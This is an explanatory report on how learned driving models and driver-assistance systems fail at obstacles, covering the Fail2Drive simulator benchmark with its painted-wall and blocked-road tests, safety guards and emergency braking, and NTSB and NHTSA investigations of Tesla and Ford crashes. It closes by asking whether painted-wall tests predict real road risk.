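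## Simulation tests of learned driving models

In a simulator, testers can send a driving model down the same road twice, with the same traffic, and add a wall the second time, which is rarely possible with a real car. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned models this way. The four best drove the open road almost perfectly, but none completed a run with a wall across the road. One of the four has lidar, and another gets the positions of surrounding objects directly from the simulator.

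### How the paired tests work

The tests run in CARLA, an open-source simulator that many driving researchers use. The simulation is closed-loop, meaning that the model's steering and braking move the simulated car, and the simulator then generates the images its cameras would record from the new position. With recorded video, the next image would be the same whatever the model did.

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes, which average 219 metres. The first route in each pair has either a standard CARLA situation, of the kind the models trained on, or only ordinary driving. The second has the same road, starting point and traffic, with one change from one of 17 classes.

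Each model drove every route three times with different random seeds. The driving score measures how far the car got, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. The success rate is stricter and counts only routes that the car completed cleanly. The main score is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

On the changed routes, the model TransFuser++ had a driving score of 75.4 and a success rate of 61.1%, which gives a harmonic mean of 67.5. If a model never succeeds, its harmonic mean is zero, however far it drives before failing.

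| Model | Input | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Fall in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera, language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 16.5% |
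| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 25.0% |

Orion's performance fell only slightly on the changed routes, but it completed fewer than half of them. Impossible routes can't explain most of the failures, because a rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data completed 95.3% of the changed routes.

How much the four strongest models lost depended heavily on the type of change:

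| Type of change | Examples | Average fall in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless change, so the car should drive on | Roadworks in the opposite lane, a picture of a child on a bus stop | 4.4% |
| Unfamiliar reason to brake | An animal crossing, a car ahead with no brake lights | 7.2% |
| Unfamiliar thing to steer around | A car parked at an odd angle, an unusual object in the lane | 33.6% |
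| Unfamiliar manoeuvre | Waiting at a blocked road, following people on foot | 53.6% |

The first row measures false alarms, which most painted-wall tests leave out. Overall, the models coped well on these routes, although SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% more slowly and PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox that was not in its way. This is limited evidence of good judgement, because a model that keeps driving in almost any situation will also cope with the harmless changes but fail at a blocked road.

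### The wall and the blocked road

In the wall scenario, a wall blocks the road for 60 seconds and then disappears, so the car has to stop, wait and drive on. The wall shows a full-size picture of a road in four of the five cases and bricks in the other. The harmonic mean fell from around 100 to 0 for all four models.

SimLingo planned its path along the road pictured on the wall and identified a vehicle in the picture. TransFuser++ did not react to the wall either, even though it has lidar.

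The picture can't fully explain the failures, because a score of zero means the models also failed at the brick wall. PlanT 2.0 doesn't use camera images, so no picture could have misled it. In one run SimLingo responded to a wall, but it changed lanes instead of stopping, and collided. A more basic problem is that CARLA's standard training scenarios include only obstacles that a car can get past, so the models had no examples of stopping and waiting at a fully blocked road.

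The matching route for this scenario has no obstacle, so the comparison shows that the wall caused the failures but not how much the picture on it contributed. Testing a plain wall in the same place as each printed one would have measured that. A score of zero also does not mean that every run ended in a crash, since a car that stopped and never set off again would also have failed.

In a similar scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5%, even though the model receives the objects' exact positions. TransFuser++'s fell by 26.7%, the smallest drop of the four models, but it still did not stop reliably. TransFuser++ had seen trucks and vans in training, which may be why it did better here than at the wall.

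### The gap between sensing and acting

TransFuser++ outputs a box around each object it detects as well as a driving plan, so researchers can trace some of its failures to planning or recognition. In a planning failure on one blocked road, it correctly detected a vehicle but planned to continue at full speed, and crashed. In a recognition failure, the network produced no box for an unfamiliar obstacle in the lane, although the lidar data clearly showed it. A better sensor would not have fixed either failure.

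Every model performed poorly with unfamiliar obstacles, with a harmonic mean of 22.8 for TransFuser++ and between 11 and 12 for the other three. Many of these obstacles came from the same source as CARLA's standard objects, so an unfamiliar graphic style probably doesn't explain the result.

The roadworks scenarios show more precisely what the models had learned to respond to. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33.2 to 0, while SimLingo fell only from 75.7 to 56.1. PlanT 2.0 depended on the traffic cones instead, and fell from 100 to 0 when they were removed, even though the sign was still there.

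These models learn by imitating demonstrations. If roadworks in the demonstrations always have the same sign and cones, a model can imitate them equally well by changing lanes for cones or by changing lanes for anything in the way, so training does not favor the more general rule. A car can therefore hit an obstacle that its lidar has detected, because the driving policy has not learned to stop for that kind of object. The lidar-equipped Leapmotor that drove into a truck in Dongchedi's test may have failed in a similar way.

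The models also depended on familiar patterns when responding to animals and people. Two of them were more likely to respond correctly to animals with human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs or crocodiles. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. It slowed down, but its written description often included a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

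The evidence so far is discouraging on whether a language model can supply some of the missing common sense. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested SimLingo with and without its written reasoning on another set of CARLA routes. The reasoning improved driving on 14.5% of the routes and made it worse on 23.6%.

### Newer models and retraining

Newer models do better on both the familiar and the changed routes in Fail2Drive, but the gap between the two has not narrowed. On the public leaderboard as of July 2026, TransFuser v6, a successor to TransFuser++, completes 70.7% of the changed routes, and BridgeDrive completes 75.0%. Their harmonic means fall by 18.4% and 16.1% from the familiar routes to the changed ones, about the same as the 16.3% average in the original test.

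Readers also can't tell from an overall score whether a model stops for a wall. If only five of the 100 changed routes have a wall, a model could fail all five and still complete 95% of the routes.

One remedy is to train a model on its own mistakes. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found in *RoG-DAgger* that SimLingo's training data contained few near-collisions, although the model often got into them when it drove. They let SimLingo drive in CARLA and had a rule-based expert take over either after a violation or shortly before a collision became unavoidable. They then trained SimLingo further on about 51,000 samples from these runs.

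Retraining raised the model's success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes from 55% to 66% and barely changed its rate on the familiar routes. On fully blocked roads, the retrained model slowed and stopped, whereas the original often kept its speed and hit the blocking vehicle. The training routes included no fully blocked roads, so the model had probably learned something more general about obstacles in its path.

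### A rule-based guard

Another approach is to leave the learned model alone and check its commands before they reach the car. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built such a guard for TFv6, which uses cameras, lidar and radar. Its main rule works as follows:

1. It takes the path that the network has planned and marks out a corridor around it.
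2. It searches the corridor for obstacles, using the network's own detections and the radar. The radar check responds to any solid object, whether or not the network has recognised it.
3. It calculates the distance needed to stop from the car's speed, its braking and the response delay.
4. If the gap is too short, it replaces the network's command with the closest one that is safe, which may mean braking.

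The guard raised TFv6's success rate on the changed routes from 70.7% to 81.3%. Pedestrian collisions occurred on 3.0% of routes, down from 6.3%, and collisions with fixed parts of the scene on 7.7%, down from 15.0%. In one illustrated case, the network accelerated towards a painted wall as if the road were open, and the guard overrode it. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do not give a success rate for the wall routes.

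The guard also made the car drive more slowly. The share of routes penalized for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more runs timed out. On the familiar routes, where the guard had less to correct, the driving score fell from 90.2 to 86.7.

These tests also simulate the radar. On a real road, the guard could miss a foam wall. It could also brake for a bridge, because the corridor filters out objects beside the road but not necessarily those above it.

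*ROSE-Drive* (2026), an add-on system for existing driving models, has the highest reported score. It apparently raises BridgeDrive's success rate on the changed routes from 75% to 94%, close to the rate of the rule-based program with full access to the simulator. Fail2Drive's rules prohibit training on its scenarios, and the score measures performance on unfamiliar hazards only if the developers improved the system on other routes.

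### Emergency braking and false alarms in AlpaSim

A separate emergency brake can also make up for a learned model that doesn't slow down, but it has to decide which objects are in the way. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) measured how this decision affects false alarms in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that recreates scenes from recorded drives.

The learned model drives using a front camera, and the brake runs an off-the-shelf object detector on images from the same camera. Adding the brake reduced the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11 out of 150. The images therefore contained enough information to avoid many of these collisions, but the learned model had not acted on it. In 64% of the front collisions without the brake, the model's last plan included no slowing.

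The braking system estimates an object's position from the bottom edge of the box that the detector draws around it, and ignores objects outside a corridor around the planned path. Parked cars caused most of the false alarms, because the box around a car seen at an angle is wider than the space the car takes up on the road and can extend into the corridor. Hiratsuka and colleagues reduced the problem by using only the middle of the bottom edge and narrowing the corridor.

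They compared settings on recordings of 41 runs with a front collision and 62 without any incident:

| Part of the bottom edge used | Corridor width on each side of the path | Collisions with braking at least 1 s before impact | Incident-free runs with needless braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (chosen setting) | 1.3 m | 29 of 41 | 19 of 62 |
| 70% | 1.3 m | 32 of 41 | 22 of 62 |
| 70% | 1.45 m | 34 of 41 | 24 of 62 |
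| 100% | 1.6 m | 36 of 41 | 38 of 62 |

The loosest setting caught seven more collisions than the chosen one but doubled the number of runs with needless braking. It also required fewer detections before braking, so the geometry may not account for the whole difference. Even the chosen setting would brake needlessly too often for a real car, about once every minute and a half if each run lasts about 27 seconds, as in one of the team's timing tests.

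The narrower corridor also caused misses. Six of the 12 at-fault collisions that remained in one set of runs involved obstacles about 2 metres to the side, which entered the corridor too late or not at all. The number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to an average of 24. AlpaSim's scoring doesn't count these collisions as the car's fault, so it rewards a brake that is too sensitive.

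The improvement may be smaller on new scenes, because the team tuned and tested the brake on the same 150 scenes. The detector recognizes only people and six types of vehicle, so this brake, unlike the radar guard, would not be expected to respond to a log or a painted wall.

### From simulation to real vehicles

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested research models in CARLA, which has simplified graphics, and they do not claim that their results transfer directly to real cars. But they argue that a model has to be robust in CARLA before it can be robust on real roads. This is reasonable for models trained in CARLA, but a production system trained on real footage might fail in CARLA just because the graphics are unfamiliar.

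The wall result doesn't apply to every camera-based car, since Teslas with HW4 stopped for Kyle Paul's printed wall. The cause of the failures is more likely to apply to other systems than the failure rate is. Any system that learns by imitation can come to rely on the wrong cue if that cue and the obstacle always appear together in its training data.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) applied the paired method to real images. It took a few hundred camera frames with a pedestrian near the car's path, digitally removed the pedestrian, and compared six driving models' plans for the two versions. A model's rank on two standard benchmarks did not predict how it handled these scenes. Some models appeared safe only because they planned to drive a short distance, while others planned to drive as far as a human would but did not yield. The test compares plans for single moments, so it can't show whether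 a car would have braked a second later.

In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate hazardous traffic situations in the CARLA driving simulator. They then adjusted the paths of nearby cars to block the test car's view and its escape routes. Three learned driving models crashed in an average of 82% of the resulting scenarios.

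The team recreated two of these situations on a closed road with a real automated vehicle and ran each one 15 times. In the first, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction, and the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 runs (73.3%). In the second, a scooter accelerated towards the vehicle as it turned left, and the vehicle failed to change its path in nine runs (60%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates are wide, at 45% to 92% for the pedestrian and 32% to 84% for the scooter.

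The real-vehicle test shows that the hazards aren't only artefacts of the simulator. Liu and colleagues call it definitive evidence that their scenarios identify physical risks, but it doesn't show that simulation can predict how often a particular car will fail. The real vehicle ran different software from the simulated ones, and the team kept the vehicle's identity confidential. They also limited its speed for safety. They did not report how far away the pedestrian was when they stepped out, so readers can't tell in how many runs a good driver would have reacted in time. Both hazards were ordinary road users, so the test provides no evidence about walls or other unusual objects.

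## Crash records, investigations and incidents on real roads

Most of the obstacles that driver-assistance systems have failed to respond to in real crashes were ordinary: lorries crossing the road, stopped cars, police cars parked at an earlier accident, and vehicles ahead in glare or dust. None of the investigations described here involves a painted wall. Because these obstacles were not staged, the records are more realistic than any test. But they consist mostly of failures, and the many times the same system responded correctly are rarely recorded.

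### Lorries crossing the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The lorry was turning across a divided highway, and the car hit it at 74 mph without braking. Tesla said neither the driver nor Autopilot had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. It was the first fatal crash involving partial automation that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, according to its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

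A very similar crash killed the driver of a Tesla Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. He had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier. A lorry pulled out across the highway. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer at 69 mph.

These two crashes are the closest real equivalent to the painted wall. In each, a large solid surface blocked the lane, and in Williston it was close in colour to the sky behind it. A trailer also stands high off the ground, so a camera can record open road underneath. Both cars had radar, but it did not solve the problem. A lorry crossing at right angles has almost no motion of its own along the car's path, so its echo resembles that of a bridge or a sign, and designers often programmed the software to ignore such echoes.

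The crashes had causes besides appearance. Emergency braking systems at the time were designed mainly to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead, not the side of one crossing the road. Both highways had junctions where traffic could cross. Tesla intended Autosteer for roads without such junctions, but the software let drivers use it on these highways.

### Emergency vehicles and the last second

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the investigation started with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones, and covered about 765,000 cars.

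By June 2022, NHTSA had examined 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. Electrek quotes the agency's finding that, on average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact". Because this is an average, Autopilot may not have given up control within the last second in all 16 crashes.

At 60 mph a car covers 27 metres in a second but needs about 45 metres to stop, even if the driver brakes hard without delay. A driver who got control back that late could not have avoided the crash by braking. The finding is good evidence that Autopilot did not respond in time, but it does not establish why Autopilot handed back control. Electrek suspects late detection, which may explain some of these crashes. In others, the driver may have switched Autopilot off by braking or steering hard at the last moment. NHTSA found that AEB had intervened in about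 half of the 16 crashes, so at least those cars still responded to the hazard.

A crash can still enter the federal records if the driver-assistance system gives up control in the last second. Under a standing order NHTSA issued in 2021, manufacturers must report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order applies when someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or the crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

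Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in December 2023. To address NHTSA's complaint that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse, the recall made the visual alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver. It was not meant to improve the software's detection of obstacles such as parked fire engines. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, after crashes in cars that already had it.

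The problem may extend beyond Autopilot. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closure on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, past cones and flares, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, so this crash can't yet count as a failure of the software.

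### Ford BlueCruise and stopped cars

Two crashes in early 2024 involved Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es with cameras and radar. Each hit a stopped car at night, and neither the driver nor the system braked.

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (limit) | 75 mph (70) | 72 mph (45, roadworks) |
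| Obstacle | Honda stopped in the centre lane | Two cars stopped in the left lane |
| Longest possible view of it | 396 m, about 12 s | 160 m, about 5 s |
| Driver | Looking mostly at the navigation screen | Impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

A car at these speeds needs 80 to 86 metres to stop, assuming it responds after half a second and brakes hard on a dry road. Both roads therefore gave a long enough view to stop in time, unless other traffic blocked it. In San Antonio the road was lit, and another driver had swerved around the Honda moments earlier. In Philadelphia a car ahead also swerved away, and the NTSB could not establish how long it had hidden the stopped cars from the Ford.

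The Philadelphia car recorded what its sensors detected in the last two seconds before impact. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the system was tracking a moving vehicle, probably the one that had swerved. It first detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, from about 15 metres away. The NTSB thinks this detection came from the radar, because the camera system had found no threat. The confidence level of the detection was too low for the software to apply the brakes. The software requested a driver warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

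One of Ford's design choices also affected both crashes. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving, even if they detect it. Ford told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid braking for signs, bridges and other objects that can be mistaken for stopped cars at long range. The owner's manual doesn't mention this limit. AEB still operates at these speeds, but it requires high confidence from the combined camera and radar data. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that level for a stationary car in the conditions of these crashes.

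To reduce needless stops caused by false alarms, Ford accepted that its system would miss more stationary cars at high speed, and relied on drivers to catch those misses. The drivers in these crashes did not catch them. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second, in three short glances. Each glance reset the timer on the system meant to warn him about looking away.

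The Mach-E had done well in the main safety programmes' AEB tests, but none of those tests involved approaching a stationary car at more than about 50 mph, so a buyer could not have learned of this weakness from the results.

Even late braking would have helped. The NTSB calculates that a car at 74 mph that starts braking 146 feet (45 metres) from a stopped car hits it at about 39 mph. One study estimates that the risk of a serious or fatal injury is 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

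### FSD in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation, covering 2.4 million Teslas, into FSD crashes where the cameras had a poor view of the road (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed second stage that can lead to a recall request. The upgrade document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

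The investigation concerns software that Tesla added when it began to remove radar from its cars in 2021. The software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

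Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA remains concerned about the updated version.

The latest investigation document appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026. NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to warn the driver once conditions get worse. Rober's fog test lacked these measurements. NHTSA also requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of using only cameras. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents.

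NHTSA has not concluded that FSD is defective. A timeline that Digital Trends published after the October 2026 crash in Fairfield shows no later stage of the agency's investigation. The figure of nine crashes among 3.2 million cars means little without knowing how many miles those cars drove on FSD in glare or fog.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

A second FSD investigation, PE25012, suggests that the system's problems are not limited to unusual obstacles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents in which FSD allegedly broke traffic law, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The most common complaints are that cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Six of the crashes happened after a car ran a red light.

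These scenes were ordinary, since traffic lights and lane markings must be among the most common things in Tesla's training data. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think the error might be repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since fixed the problem there. A system can therefore handle most junctions correctly and still fail repeatedly at one whose layout or signals it misinterprets.

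An attentive driver has several seconds to notice that a car isn't braking for a stopped vehicle, but much less time when a car waiting at a red light suddenly sets off. NHTSA is examining whether drivers got enough warning to supervise such manoeuvres.

The scope includes approaches to railway crossings. US senators had asked for an investigation of these in a letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey, that cited NBC News reports of at least six owners who described near-collisions or crashes. Digital Trends describes a case in which a driver said that FSD did not slow down for a crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved only at the last moment. Like the wall in the wall test, a moving train is a large obstacle across the whole road, but the fog may explain this failure even if FSD can normally recognize a train.

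### Two incidents from August 2026

On 21 August a Tesla owner posted dashcam footage of his HW3 car, running FSD v14.1 Lite, driving over a log. Electrek reports that the car was travelling at 32 mph on a wet, foggy country road and neither braked nor swerved. From that speed a car needs about 20 metres to stop on a dry road and a few more on a wet one. The owner said he should have been paying attention but that "the car definitely should have stopped".

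The footage shows that this version can miss a log, but not why it did. The fog may have hidden the log, the network may not have treated it as an obstacle, or the software may have judged it low enough to drive over. Repeating the drive with the same log in clear weather would help separate the first explanation from the other two. The clip drew more than 800,000 views, and a clip of a car stopping normally for a log would probably have drawn far fewer.

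The same month, a passenger in Austin, Texas, filmed a Tesla robotaxi turning towards a kerb extension protected by flexible plastic posts. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, the car hesitated, edged forward several times and then drove over the posts. Nobody was hurt. The car had no driver, so this was not a Level 2 system, and results from it don't carry over directly to FSD (Supervised). The hesitation suggests that the software had detected an obstacle. If so, the error was in planning the car's response, as in some of the simulated failures.

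Weeks earlier, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy had said that the company's driverless cars had covered more than 380,000 miles without a "significant incident". Even if that is correct, the true rate could be as high as one every 127,000 miles, at 95% confidence. Whether driving over posts would count as significant depends on Tesla's definition. The company had by then filed 22 incident reports about its automated driving system with federal authorities, so its threshold for "significant" is evidently higher than the authorities' threshold for a report.

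### Complaints about false alarm braking

Many owners have also complained of the opposite error, unexpected braking. In February 2022, after 354 complaints, NHTSA opened an investigation into sudden braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. When it closed the case on 29 June 2026, it had received 1,182 complaints directly and 25,731 reports from Tesla, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The agency puts the total at 25,900, which is lower than the sum, presumably because many incidents appear in more than one source. That is about one for every 27 of the 695,000 cars investigated. None of the reports involved a crash.

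According to The BRAKE Report, a trade publication, NHTSA closed the case because reports had fallen from 45 in 2024 to three in the first part of 2026, and it had found no pattern of cars leaving their lane or risking a collision. Software updates may have fixed the fault, but some owners may also have got used to the braking, stopped using the cruise control or sold the car. If the software became less sensitive, it may also have missed more real obstacles, but the complaint data can't show this.

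Owners experience needless braking far more often than a missed obstacle, so a company that judged its software mainly by the number of complaints would make it too reluctant to brake. The absence of crashes in this case also suggests that needless braking is usually much less dangerous than a missed obstacle, although a driver hit from behind may not know that needless braking was the cause.

### What the crash counts leave out

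From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes to NHTSA under the 2021 order, about 85% of the total for all makers. Nine other makers reported fewer than ten each. Makers differ greatly in how they find out about crashes, so these counts don't show that Teslas crash more often.

Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data that the cars sent automatically. Ford's cars also transmit data, but not whether an airbag has gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators got in touch. Ford had reported 17 incidents by around that time. It had learned of one of them from data sent by the car, and that one happened during a test of a system under development. The NTSB concludes that the crash database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of these crashes.

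Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes an audit, opened in August 2025, into whether Tesla files its crash reports on time. Electrek complains that Tesla has the important details redacted in nearly all its reports, which prevents outsiders from sorting the crashes by obstacle.

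Even a complete count of crashes wouldn't give a crash rate without the number of miles driven with the system on. If one maker has 100 crashes in 100 million miles and another has 10 in 5 million, the second has a tenth as many crashes but twice the rate. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that makers report this mileage, but NHTSA never required it. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA did ask Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. That would give an overall rate for FSD, but not a rate for fog or glare unless Tesla also separates the miles by weather.

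The source of the reports also affects how dangerous the incidents appear. In PE25012, only 3 of the 44 complaints from the public involved a crash, compared with 11 of the 14 incidents from makers' reports and the media. Makers have to report only crashes, but owners can also complain about frightening incidents that didn't end in one. A study based on makers' reports alone would therefore suggest that running a red light nearly always ends in a collision.

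Crash records also leave out obstacles that the software missed but the driver braked for in time. If drivers catch 99% of misses, each recorded crash stands for about 100 misses. Trends are hard to interpret because the share that drivers catch can change. Suppose an older version misses 1,000 obstacles and drivers catch 99% of them, leaving ten crashes. If a newer version misses only 100, but drivers have come to trust it and catch only 90%, there are still ten crashes.

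These figures are invented, but the second part of the example is realistic. The NTSB attributes both Ford crashes partly to drivers' overreliance on the system. It also cites an IIHS study of older Nissan and BMW models, which found that cars with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as AEB. Interventions can also make the software look worse than it is, since some drivers take over when the car is about to brake anyway.

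### From a test result to a road risk

A test estimates how likely a car is to miss an obstacle once it meets one. To turn this into a risk on the road, you also need to know how often cars meet that obstacle:

misses per mile = encounters per mile × chance of a miss

The table uses invented figures for two obstacles.

| | Rare obstacle | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per encounter | 10 million | 10,000 |
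| Chance of a miss | 50% | 1% |
| Miles per miss | 20 million | 1 million |
| Misses in a billion miles | 50 | 1,000 |

If a car fails half of its test runs with the rare obstacle and 1% with the common one, the common obstacle would still cause 20 times as many misses on the road, 1,000 in a billion miles compared with 50, because the car meets it far more often. Halving the miss rate for the common obstacle would prevent 500 misses over that distance, ten times as many as a perfect response to the rare one. The number of crashes would also depend on how often the driver fails to react in time after a miss.

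No one appears to have published figures for how often cars encounter logs, stopped cars or crossing lorries in their lane. Carmakers with large connected fleets could estimate these rates from the cars' recordings. The chance of a miss must also be measured in tests that match conditions on the road. The Mach-E's results at up to 50 mph are of little use for predicting a miss when approaching a stopped car at 72 mph at night, so encounters would have to be counted separately by speed and light.

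Common obstacles are much harder to test than unusual ones. A few runs are enough to discover that a car misses an obstacle half the time, but showing with 95% confidence that it misses one less than 1% of the time takes 299 runs without a failure. Staged tests are therefore good at finding large weaknesses. Small failure rates at common obstacles may cause more crashes, but measuring them will mostly require fleet data.

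### Is a test with a painted wall informative?

Many people dismissed Rober's wall because no driver will ever meet one, and the crash records support them. The investigations concern lorries, stopped cars, emergency vehicles, poor visibility and traffic lights. The ability to stop for printed walls would not clearly have prevented any of the crashes described here. Electrek defended the video but agreed that the fog and rain tests were more relevant than the wall, and the reduced-visibility investigation supports that view.

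People usually reply that the painted wall reveals a weakness that also affects how these systems respond to common obstacles. The strength of this argument depends on which weakness they mean.

There is little evidence from real roads of driver-assistance systems mistaking a solid surface for open space. The best example is the Williston crash, where a pale trailer stood against the sky. But the car's emergency braking wasn't designed to respond to crossing lorries, so it might have failed to brake for a bright red trailer too.

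There is more support for the broader claim that the car may not brake for a solid object in its lane unless the camera software recognises it as a threat. The Philadelphia crash is the clearest case, since the radar apparently detected the stopped car and the system still did not brake. The log may be another case, and Autopilot's failure at the wall also fits. But these failures may have different causes and need different remedies. Training the software on pictures of roads could fix the failure at the wall without helping a Ford travelling at 72 mph brake for a dark, stopped car. For that, Ford would have to improve the sensors or accept more false alarms.

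The reduced-visibility crashes are a less convincing parallel to the printed wall. Glare and dust remove information from the camera's image, while a printed wall in clear weather produces a sharp but misleading image, so a car could handle one well and the other badly. The red-light cases have no obvious connection to the wall.

The reply also implies that, if the wall test measures a general weakness, software versions that stop for the wall should have fewer crashes per mile into stationary objects than versions that don't. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the software version in each reduced-visibility crash and for mileage by driving mode and vehicle model. It could make a rough comparison if it also had mileage for each software version and the same information for crashes into stationary objects. The comparison would have to account for newer versions running on newer cars, which often have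 better cameras.

Until then, a failure at the wall is a good reason to test the same car with more common obstacles, but it doesn't show how dangerous the car is. An unlit car stopped in the lane, approached at 70 mph at night, would be a better next test than another printed wall. Drivers do encounter such cars, and two crashes that the NTSB investigated show that a well-rated system can fail to brake for a stopped car at that speed.
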